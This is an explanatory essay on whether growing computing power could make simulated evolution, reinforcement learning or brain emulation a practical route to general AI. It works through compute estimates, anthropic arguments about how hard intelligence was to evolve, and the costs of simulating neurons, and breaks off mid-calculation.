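# Can growing computing power make simulation a practical route to artificial intelligence?

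## What does it mean to get intelligence out of a simulation?

A computer simulation imitates a process by calculating, step by step, how something changes. Weather services simulate the atmosphere this way, and engineers simulate bridges under load. One old idea in artificial intelligence (AI) is to simulate something that gives rise to intelligence and then use whatever intelligence appears. In 1960 the American engineer Lawrence Fogel was trying to generate AI by simulated evolution, breeding simple abstract machines that made predictions.

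Simulation is attractive because the designer need not understand how intelligence works. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, a report by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, calls evolution a promising route to general intelligence because researchers can begin without a complete picture of how to build an intelligent agent. The computer scientist Jeff Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time (memory, attention, planning and dozens more) and then somehow fit them together. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) uses "general AI" to mean, roughly, AI as smart as humans or smarter, and does not define intelligence further. That rough definition is enough for most of what follows.

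### Three routes

The simulation-based approach takes three main forms, which differ in what the computer simulates.

A programmer can simulate an evolving population by filling an artificial world with simple agents and letting those that do better leave more copies of themselves. Improvement happens across generations, so no single agent has to learn anything. Supporters of this approach point out that evolution on Earth produced human minds by a similar process.

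A programmer can instead simulate a world in which an agent learns during its own lifetime, by trial and error. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of a robot arm that practises picking up virtual objects. The virtual arm can make many more attempts than a real one, which needs warehouse space, maintenance and electricity. The paper describes the method as, in effect, substituting computing power for data. Researchers call the simulated world or task in which an agent acts its *environment*.

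Evolution and learning both produce *adaptive behaviour*, which is behaviour that changes to help an agent do better in its surroundings. They can also work together. Clune describes systems in which an outer process, such as evolution, shapes a neural network that then learns during its lifetime, much as evolution shaped animal brains that learn.

The remaining route is to copy a brain that already works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the job into recording a brain's activity, mapping its physical structure, and building a computer model from both, which then needs a real or simulated body to act through. They call the model an *emulation* only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that just matches the outputs a *simulation*. Their example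 is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The rest of this discussion uses "simulation" in its wider, everyday sense, which includes emulations.

### One turn of an evolutionary algorithm

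An *evolutionary algorithm* is a program that copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that do better. Suppose the candidates are ten simulated creatures that forage on a flat plain. Twenty numbers control how each creature behaves, such as how sharply it turns when it smells food. The program starts by picking these numbers at random.

The program runs each creature for 1,000 time steps and counts the pieces of food it eats. This test is the *fitness function*, the rule that decides which candidates survive. Say the ten scores are 9, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 4. The program deletes the bottom five creatures and copies each of the top five twice, adding a small random amount to a few of the twenty numbers in each copy. Then it tests the ten copies:

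| Parent's score | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

The random changes did more harm than good here. Four copies score worse than their parents and three score better, and the average fell from 6.4 for the parents to 6 for the copies. But the whole population averaged 4 a generation ago, and the best score has since risen from 9 to 11. Selection more than makes up for the damage, and the program repeats the cycle for as long as someone pays to run it.

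Nearly all of that computation goes into the fitness function. Copying and altering 200 numbers takes a computer almost no time, whereas testing the creatures means running 10,000 time steps of simulated life in every generation. The algorithm also uses little of the information these tests produce, because it reduces each creature's 1,000 steps to a single score. That score doesn't show whether one lucky turn early on led to all the food.

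### One turn of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes more use of the individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description. An agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then sends back a new observation. Each action is scored with a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

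Many methods do this by estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. Call the estimate for situation *s* its value, *V(s)*. After each step the program corrects the estimate:

*V(s)* ← *V(s)* + *η* [*r* + *γV(s′)* − *V(s)*]

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *s′* is the agent's new situation. The number *γ*, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones, and *η* sets the size of the correction. Suppose a foraging creature is at a fork in a path, and the fork's current value is 2. It goes left and finds one piece of food, so *r* is 1, and it arrives at a spot with an estimated value of 3. With *γ* at 0.9, this step gives an estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 for the fork, which is 1.7 above its current value. With *η* at 0.1, the program closes a tenth of that gap, raising the fork's value to 2.17.

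Many programs estimate the value of each action in each situation, because the values of places alone don't determine what an agent should do. The programs usually pick the action with the highest estimate, but they sometimes need to try others, because an agent that always repeats its best-known action will never discover a better one.

A thousand steps of life can now yield a thousand corrections, whereas evolution got one score from them. Even so, the method needs a lot of experience. If the fork's true value is 3.7, the creature has to pass it about 22 times before the program has closed nine-tenths of the gap, and an interesting world contains an enormous number of forks. Rewards may also arrive long after the actions that earned them. Murphy notes that the common methods may need to interact with the environment many times before they find a good policy, which is a serious problem when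 each interaction takes a lot of resources. Simulation greatly reduces those resources but doesn't eliminate them.

### What a simulation costs

*Compute*, the amount of calculation done, is usually counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it a little more broadly, as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. *FLOP/s* is a speed, the number of these operations per second, though some authors write "FLOPS" for both the total and the speed.

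The counts are rough. The database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers. Choices like these can change a figure by a factor of about two, which hardly matters when the quantities being compared differ by many *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten).

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the largest estimated training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations (FLOP). Many of the newest models have no estimate, so larger runs may exist. A single processor working at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, would need some 30,000 years to do that much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that one of the largest AI data centres, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing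 power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The site draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. If it ran at full capacity for a year, which no real data centre manages, it would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

What a simulation of agents in a world demands follows from a simple product:

total compute ≈ number of agents × length of each trial × (cost per second of the agent + cost per second of its world)

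The number of agents includes every agent in every generation, and the seconds are simulated seconds. A larger version of the foraging experiment, with 1,000 creatures in each of 10,000 generations, would have 10^7 trials. If each trial lasts 100 simulated seconds, and each second takes 10^6 FLOP for the creature's controller and 10^9 FLOP for its surroundings, the total is about 10^18 FLOP, or 17 minutes on the single processor. Almost all of that goes to simulating the surroundings, so controllers that needed 100 times as much computation would raise the total by only a tenth.

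If each agent instead has a brain that takes 10^15 FLOP per second and a life of 20 years, and everything else stays the same, the total rises to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP. That is nearly 13 orders of magnitude more, and would take the New Carlisle site almost three centuries to run. These figures are invented, but the compute per second and the lifespan do multiply this way. Together, modest-looking changes to the agent and the trial turned an experiment that took minutes into one far beyond what any company could run today.

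The product also shows where extra computing could go. *The Temporal Singularity* (2018), a paper on simulated civilisations, lists the options as more agents, cleverer agents, more complex environments, or a faster simulation. Speed differs from the others because running the same simulation twice as fast takes the same number of FLOP but twice the FLOP/s. It can still be the limiting factor, since each generation has to wait for the one before. For example, 10,000 generations of 20 years make 200,000 years of simulated history, so the program must run 200,000 times faster than real time to finish within a year. Adding processors makes it easy to simulate a larger population in parallel, but it does much less to speed up a single long lineage.

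Brain emulation is a special case of the same formula, with one agent and no search, so the compute needed to run it depends almost entirely on the compute per second of brain activity. The formula leaves out the work of scanning and recording the brain, which more compute cannot replace.

The computing power needed to simulate each second of the world depends heavily on *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulation matches the thing it simulates. If a program divides space into a three-dimensional grid, halving the spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires shorter time steps as well. Too little detail is also a problem, because an agent that trains on unrealistic assumptions learns things that fail outside the simulation. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* adds that a robot handling objects may be easier to simulate than an ecosystem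 or the social behaviour of a group, where scientists do not understand the underlying forces well. Faster computers are of limited help in those cases because they do not supply that understanding.

### The claim

In *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, Vidal (2008) argued that the steady growth of raw computing power supplies free "computational energy" for more complex simulations. Vidal's ambition went well beyond AI, to simulating an entire universe, including its physical, biological and cultural evolution. Vidal also acknowledged some limits. Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) has no counterpart for the efficiency of algorithms. A simulation has to stay simpler than reality to be of practical use, and more computing does not always improve predictions, since chaotic systems such as the weather soon become unpredictable anyway.

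How much the last point matters depends on the route. Vidal separates models of processes as we know them from models of processes as they could be. Brain emulation is the first kind and has to match a particular brain. Simulated evolution can be the second kind, since any history that ends in intelligence would do, even if it differs from the history of life on Earth. That freedom is a large part of its appeal, but it is also why nobody can say in advance how much detail is enough.

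Clune applies the argument to AI directly. The approach he favours, in which algorithms learn as much as possible of what general AI needs, including the environments for training it, can absorb exponentially growing compute as it arrives. He also says that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and that researchers must find abstractions of it that run on the computers of the coming years. So his version rests on growth in computing together with shortcuts that nobody has yet found, whereas Vidal's remark promises only that simulations will become more complex. Neither amounts to the claim that needs testing, which is this: *growth in computing power will, within about 25 years, let a large company or a state produce general AI by simulating an evolving population, a world in which agents learn, or a brain, at a cost that compares well with other ways of building it.*

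Calling simulation a practical route to AI is a much stronger claim than calling it possible. A method is *possible* if some finite amount of computing would make it work, even if that amount exceeds anything humanity will ever have. It is *practical* only if a large company or a state could afford it and it is competitive with other methods. The $35 billion at New Carlisle gives a rough present-day scale for what such organizations can afford. If a simulation delivered human-level intelligence for a trillion dollars, ten years after another method had done so for a billion, it would be a great scientific achievement but a poor way to build AI.

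Clune expected the manual approach to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, but thought, with high uncertainty, that his own approach would reach general AI first. The leading rival to simulation is now the large language model, which doesn't fit either approach neatly because it learns mostly from human-written text. Language models also use methods from the simulation-based approach. Murphy has a chapter on reinforcement learning and language models, so a success for trial-and-error learning may support both language models and simulation.

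The choice of a 25-year horizon can change the answer. If the compute available to the largest projects grew only tenfold every five years, it would rise by two orders of magnitude in ten years, by five in 25, and by twenty in a hundred. A requirement far out of reach within a decade could therefore be easy to meet within a century, if the growth continued. Recent growth has been much faster. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute behind frontier language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, and judges that the trends behind this growth will probably continue through 2030. A 25-year horizon extends two decades past that date, which leaves time for large changes in hardware while present trends still provide some information. Answers for ten and a hundred years help to show how much any conclusion depends on the horizon.

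## Why think that evolution, rerun on a computer, would produce intelligence?

The main reason to think that simulated evolution could produce intelligence is that natural evolution already has. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) generalised this argument: if something exists in nature, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, machines far outperformed these animals.

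Moravec also had an explanation for how a blind process could get so far. Suppose a device has 40 parts, each of which can be one of two kinds. Trying every combination takes about a trillion tests. If the device is built in four stages of ten parts, with each stage tested separately, about 4,000 tests are enough. Life took a route like this, from atoms through proteins and cells to whole animals. But this works only if each stage is useful by itself, because selection cannot preserve a half-finished device that does nothing for its owner.

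He thought that AI in the 1970s mainly lacked computing power. But *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to a Moravec paper on the same theme, expresses doubt that the AI ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. The flight analogy doesn't settle that dispute, because birds show that flight is possible, but not how to build a wing.

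Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, based the argument on two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries, barring disasters or a decision to stop. He reasoned that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

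Chalmers noted that one could resist the argument by supposing that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. For clarity, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must now deny the first. This makes the argument tidier, but its weakest point, the assumption that evolution didn't need such luck, is now part of a premise that sounds like textbook biology.

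### Two arguments from one fact

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that start from the same fact. Both begin like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.

"Non-hard" roughly means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life would evolve such brains.

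The *argument from problem difficulty* continues:

3. If human intelligence was non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

It follows that engineers will probably build artificial intelligence before too long, by some method. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the last premise. They worry more about the step from evolution to engineers, because it requires an independent reason to trust the ingenuity of AI researchers. Too much trust would make evolution irrelevant, since brilliant enough engineers could solve the problem even if it had been extremely hard for evolution.

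Engineers easily do some things that evolution does not. In the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Evolution has huge populations and many generations, but it explores only small changes to what already exists. Engineers have far fewer trials, but they can plan. If planning brings a large speed-up, evolution's success puts an upper bound on how difficult the problem is for us, although the speed-up may vary a lot between problems.

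This argument supports the simulation-based approach only indirectly. If a language model reached human-level intelligence, the argument's conclusion would be true even though nobody had simulated evolution.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is about simulation itself. It keeps the two opening premises and adds one more:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for evolutionary algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection did in our evolutionary past.

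If computers could run evolutionary algorithms on the scale of natural evolution, those algorithms could produce comparable results, including human-level intelligence. That condition is the argument's only premise about computing power, and growth in computing could make it true. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, unless cleverer search methods cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude.

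Both arguments depend on the claim that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If it was hard, evolution's success is little evidence about engineers' prospects, and a faithful rerun of Earth's history would most likely not produce intelligence. Producing it reliably might require simulating a vast number of planets.

### Only winners look back

The obvious evidence that intelligence was not hard to evolve is that it evolved here. But this evidence is subject to a selection bias, because it is available only where somebody exists to observe it. *Observation selection effect*, a short reference article, introduces this bias with the more familiar example of a phone poll, which reaches only people who have phones. If only the wealthy have phones, their opinions will dominate the results.

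Shulman and Bostrom bring out the problem with two scenarios. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, evolution finds them by small improvements, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life succeeds. (The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.)

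A civilisation looking back at its past will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence was likely to evolve or not, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. Hard Intelligence, the scenario in which intelligence is unlikely to evolve, does require a universe large enough for this to happen somewhere, but an infinite universe would be large enough.

Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Bats and dolphins have it, so it probably isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because no civilisation could find itself on a planet where intelligence had not evolved.

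### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how much the mere fact of our existence should count as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you cannot see the other rooms. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

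Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Here that group is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since the size of the group makes no difference. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. So, once you know your room number,

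P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence should also make you favour, other things being equal, hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, the probability of heads is 10/1,010, or 1/101. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as it did under SSA. The two factors cancel, so the final probability of heads is one half.

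In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. Suppose you start by thinking Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely, and your reference class is all evolved intelligent beings. In both scenarios, every member of that class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Under SSA, the observation therefore has a probability of 1 either way, and your odds stay even.

SIA multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce about that many times as many planets with observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the final odds would still be 10^976 to 1 against it. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepted SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent.

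Two observations weaken this conclusion slightly. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. We also see no aliens, and if civilisations were common and spread through space, one might have occupied Earth before we evolved. SIA therefore favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly often but slowly, on planets whose civilisations rarely or never spread, though it still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability.

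Many people are suspicious of so much certainty from so little evidence. SIA also has the startling consequence that if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that you live in one. Shulman calls the argument from SIA almost a priori. People who accept SIA need almost no further evidence for the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve, but everyone else has to look at what happened on Earth.

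### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the selection effect covers only what observers needed in order to exist. Intelligence, and everything it depends on, must have evolved at least once among their ancestors, but it need not have evolved anywhere else. So if a trait also evolved separately in another branch of life, that is ordinary evidence that it evolves fairly easily.

Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a trait that observers don't need. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

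In 1976, Moravec described a film in which an octopus faced a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus spent a long while alternating between probing the bowl and returning to its lair. Then it came out, wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. Moravec also wrote of elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks so they could steal bananas at night. Shulman and Bostrom add a crow called Betty, who, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

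Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and worms also descend from it. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Complex learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved several times from a very simple start.

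Some of the stories may overstate the animals' intelligence. An article in Scientific American describes octopuses as slow learners in experiments, even though some have learned to unscrew jars from the inside, and octopuses in at least two aquariums learned to turn off the lights by squirting water at the bulbs. But the argument from convergent evolution does not require exceptional intelligence. Before learning about these animals, someone could reasonably have suspected that the hardest step in evolving intelligence lay between a worm's nerves and a crow's brain. Several lineages got past that point, so it probably did not require unusual luck, and this lowers the overall probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

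The evolution of clever animals lowers the estimated difficulty of evolving human-level intelligence, but how much depends on whether their abilities work like ours. A chess program beats people at chess with methods that are of little use for anything else. An octopus's brain might likewise use algorithms that cannot scale up to human-level thought, in which case the ease with which its abilities evolved would have little bearing on AI.

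Luck could also have come earlier, in something that all these animals inherited. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all those lineages use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their last common ancestor already had. Eyes may therefore be harder to evolve from scratch than their many origins suggest. That wormlike ancestor also had a nervous system, which arose only once on Earth and might have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. It may also have had some less visible feature that its descendants needed to evolve clever brains. If so, we can't use octopuses and crows to estimate how likely that feature was to evolve, because they all inherited it from the same ancestor.

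No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because the last stretch, from crow or chimpanzee to human, is the hard part. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, which Shulman and Bostrom say include all the other hominids. So even if the last stretch is easy, most civilisations might find no other species at their level.

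In Shulman's slides, this leaves three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves relatively easily from a worm, there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend. Only the first would support a plan to start with simple artificial creatures and rely on selection to produce intelligence. The third might not rule out the plan if engineers have already copied whatever made early neurons special. Computer models do predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they could still be missing something subtle.

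### What the dates show

The dates of evolutionary events offer another way around the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared the time humans took to appear, about 5 billion years, with the Sun's expected lifetime of about 10 billion. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so the average time needed to evolve intelligence is probably either much shorter or much longer than 10 billion years. If it were much shorter, we would expect humans to have appeared sooner. Carter concluded that it is much longer. Most planets' stars would then die before intelligence evolved, and where it did evolve, it would usually evolve late.

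Estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable have since become shorter, and Shulman and Bostrom use a figure of about 1.1 billion more years. By that figure, intelligence evolved about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. Shulman notes that if it had evolved in the first 1%, we could have inferred that it evolves very easily.

Carter's reasoning also limits how many strokes of luck there can have been. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about people who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In Hanson's example of a success, they took 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times for the two easiest locks roughly reflect their difficulty. The other three took about the same time as each other, and so would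 a lock that averaged a million years, because anyone who needed more than the hour isn't in the sample.

A *hard step* in evolution is like one of those difficult locks: its average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, so the chance of completing *n* of them in sequence is roughly proportional to *t^n*. Earth is 4.54 billion years old and its habitable period should total about 5.64 billion. Among planets like Earth where intelligence does evolve, the share where it evolves this early is therefore about

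(4.54 / 5.64)^*n*.

That figure is 80% with one hard step, 22% with seven (close to the 21% that Hanson calculated), about 1% with 20, and about four in ten billion with 100. Earth's history probably contains no more than a handful of hard steps, and luck cannot have sped up evolution continuously from the first cell to the first human.

The dates do not limit how hard each step was. Three extremely improbable steps fit them as well as three moderately improbable ones, so odds of one in 10^1000 remain possible. But the dates do restrict when the hard steps could have occurred. Hard steps tend to be far apart in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

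Mills and colleagues examined the five steps that other authors propose most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. The hard-steps model predicts this kind of even spacing.

Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation that involves no hard steps. The early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells or animals, and each could have evolved once the planet's surface had changed enough to allow it. On this view, humans evolved late because the planet took so long to become suitable for them. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, the late date is no longer evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and a simulation could supply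 good conditions from the start.

The timing argument has two other weaknesses. Extinctions might wipe out the organisms that carry an innovation, forcing evolution to repeat a hard step, and the simple model would then undercount such steps. Shulman and Bostrom think this matters much less than it first appears if catastrophes happen at plausible rates. It is harder to rule out that evolution usually reaches a dead end early. If nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, the first kind to appear takes over, and only a rare kind can evolve into a human-level brain, then most planets would get stuck, but the timing of evolution on the successful ones would not look unusual.

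Taking the animals and the dates together, Shulman and Bostrom find perhaps moderate support for the non-hard premise under SSA. Much of that support depends on the view that the innovations most relevant to AI came after the first nervous systems. That view seems reasonable for simulated evolution, since the programmer can skip the origin of life and photosynthesis.

### What luck adds to the bill

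The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has estimated that the nervous systems in our evolutionary past did about 10^41 FLOP, a figure known as the *evolution anchor*. If Earth was the only planet among *N* where intelligence evolved, the obvious correction is to multiply the estimate by *N*. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online forum discussion, opens with the worry that *N* could be 10^1000, which would make the estimate useless.

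One reply, which Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* attributes to John Schulman (not Carl Shulman), was that multiplying by *N* overstates the computation needed. Running *N* separate worlds and keeping the best is much less useful than running one world *N* times as long, because the long run keeps every hard step it has completed, while each separate world starts from the beginning.

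Ege Erdil combined this point with a model of Hanson's in which an expanding civilisation arises on about one planet in 10^20. Since the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as *t^n*, making up a factor of 10^20 takes only about 10^(20/*n*) times as much running time:

| Number of hard steps | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times |
| 2 | 10^10 times |
| 3 | about 5 million times |
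| 6 | about 2,000 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

More hard steps mean a smaller correction. The overall odds are fixed at one in 10^20, so with more steps each one is less improbable, and extra time helps with all of them. Hanson estimated about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that the correction was likely to be within six orders of magnitude. In a draft report, Ahuja and Schmidt therefore put the corrected anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

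That upper figure is only as reliable as Hanson's estimate of one in 10^20, which comes from a model of aliens that have never been observed. With odds of one in 10^1000 and six hard steps, the same formula gives a correction of about 167 orders of magnitude. The forum discussion includes a more general form of this objection, that *N* could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe, so a correction that keeps growing with *N*, however slowly, has no upper limit.

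Erdil also argued for making no correction at all. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years, that period is probably too short to contain a hard step, because hard steps in Hanson's model are on average about 300 million years apart. Someone in the forum discussion added that if the transition from apes to humans were a typical hard step, there would have to be around a hundred such steps, which the dates rule out.

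This reply is strong if the last step could begin only once there were apes. With five hard steps, the chance that any particular one took less than 10 million years is about 1%. But if the same breakthrough could have happened in many kinds of animal over hundreds of millions of years, its arrival in an ape would not be surprising. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, describes how that might work. One part of the mind improves gradually by ordinary selection, working alongside a crude version of a second part. Then a far better version of the second part appears by luck and replaces the crude one, and the first part makes it useful at once. The hard step could therefore fall between chimpanzee and human.

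One participant in the discussion suggested that evolution on Earth might just as well have been unlucky, and put a 10% chance on the anchor being ten times too low and a 10% chance on its being ten times too high. The reply was that we see no other civilisations, which suggests good luck somewhere in our past unless something usually stops civilisations after they appear. If all that luck was in the origin of life, a programmer who starts with working artificial neurons need not repeat it. If it was in the wiring of the first nervous systems, or in the change from ape to human, the program would have to rediscover that step by searching.

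## How much computing would it take to repeat what evolution did?

Expressing evolution's work in FLOP requires deciding what to count, because evolution didn't calculate anything. Most of the computing in simulated evolution goes into evaluating the fitness function, which for an artificial mind probably means letting it develop, learn and think. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted brain activity. They estimated how many neurons (nerve cells) are alive at any one time, how much computing it takes to simulate each one, and how long evolution took.

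Counting only organisms with nervous systems leaves out most of life, since the world contains about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other cells without nuclei but only about 10^19 insects. Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because a programmer whose computer runs on electricity does not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They note that AI researcher Eric Baum places some of the developments that matter for AI earlier, because the organisation of the genome may have made evolution better at searching. If Baum is right, a program that starts with neurons needs a substitute for something that took evolution billions of years.

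A blog post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, objects to counting neurons at all. When a child learns, brain activity directly improves the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity as the computation used for learning. Natural selection changes DNA instead, and an animal's thoughts, like its heart and digestion, affect the next generation's DNA only through the number of offspring it leaves. This is a fair description of evolution, but there is still a reason to count neurons, because a programmer has to run a brain to find out how good it is. Whether the programmer must also simulate hearts, guts and landscapes is a separate question.

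### From insects to neurons

Insects dominate the neuron count. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately erred on the high side by assuming that all 10^19 insects have as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and tiny marine crustaceans, for a total of 10^25.

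Before farming, humans had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons, since there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10^11 neurons each.

### What one neuron costs

The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behaviour the programmer wants to reproduce. The simplest models add up incoming signals and fire when the total crosses a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model also tracks the electric currents that flow through the cell's outer membrane. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that an extremely simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s and Hodgkin-Huxley about 1.2 million. More detailed models divide each neuron into many compartments and calculate the currents in each, which raises the requirement by another three or four orders of magnitude. A model that treats a whole group of neurons as one unit can need two or three orders of magnitude less computing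 power per neuron than the simple kind. The full range therefore runs from about 1 FLOP/s per neuron to about 10^10.

The Hodgkin-Huxley figure matches a well-known comparison by Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* A blog post, *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, lists the number of operations each model needs per millisecond of simulated time: 5 for a basic threshold model, 13 for Izhikevich's own model and 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley, which comes to 1.2 million per simulated second. By this count, Izhikevich's model produces the same firing patterns as Hodgkin-Huxley with about a ninetieth of the computation. But Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the time steps must be for an accurate solution, and found that the two models then need about the same amount of computation. So even for a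 single well-studied model, the computation needed can change by a large factor depending on the accuracy the programmer demands.

Estimates for whole human brains vary just as widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces figures that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple firing neurons, 10^22 if the simulation includes detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if it also includes the cells' chemistry. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so these figures work out to 10^7, 10^11 and 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron. They are higher than the per-neuron figures above, probably because each human neuron has thousands of connections that also need simulating.

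Simulated creatures don't need realistic neurons, only parts from which selection can build something clever. This is a reason to favour the lower estimates of the computing required, but it doesn't prove that so little would be enough.

### Redoing the sum

Shulman and Bostrom imagined squeezing a billion years of evolution into a single year, which means running everything a billion times faster than real time. The speed required is

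neurons alive × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9.

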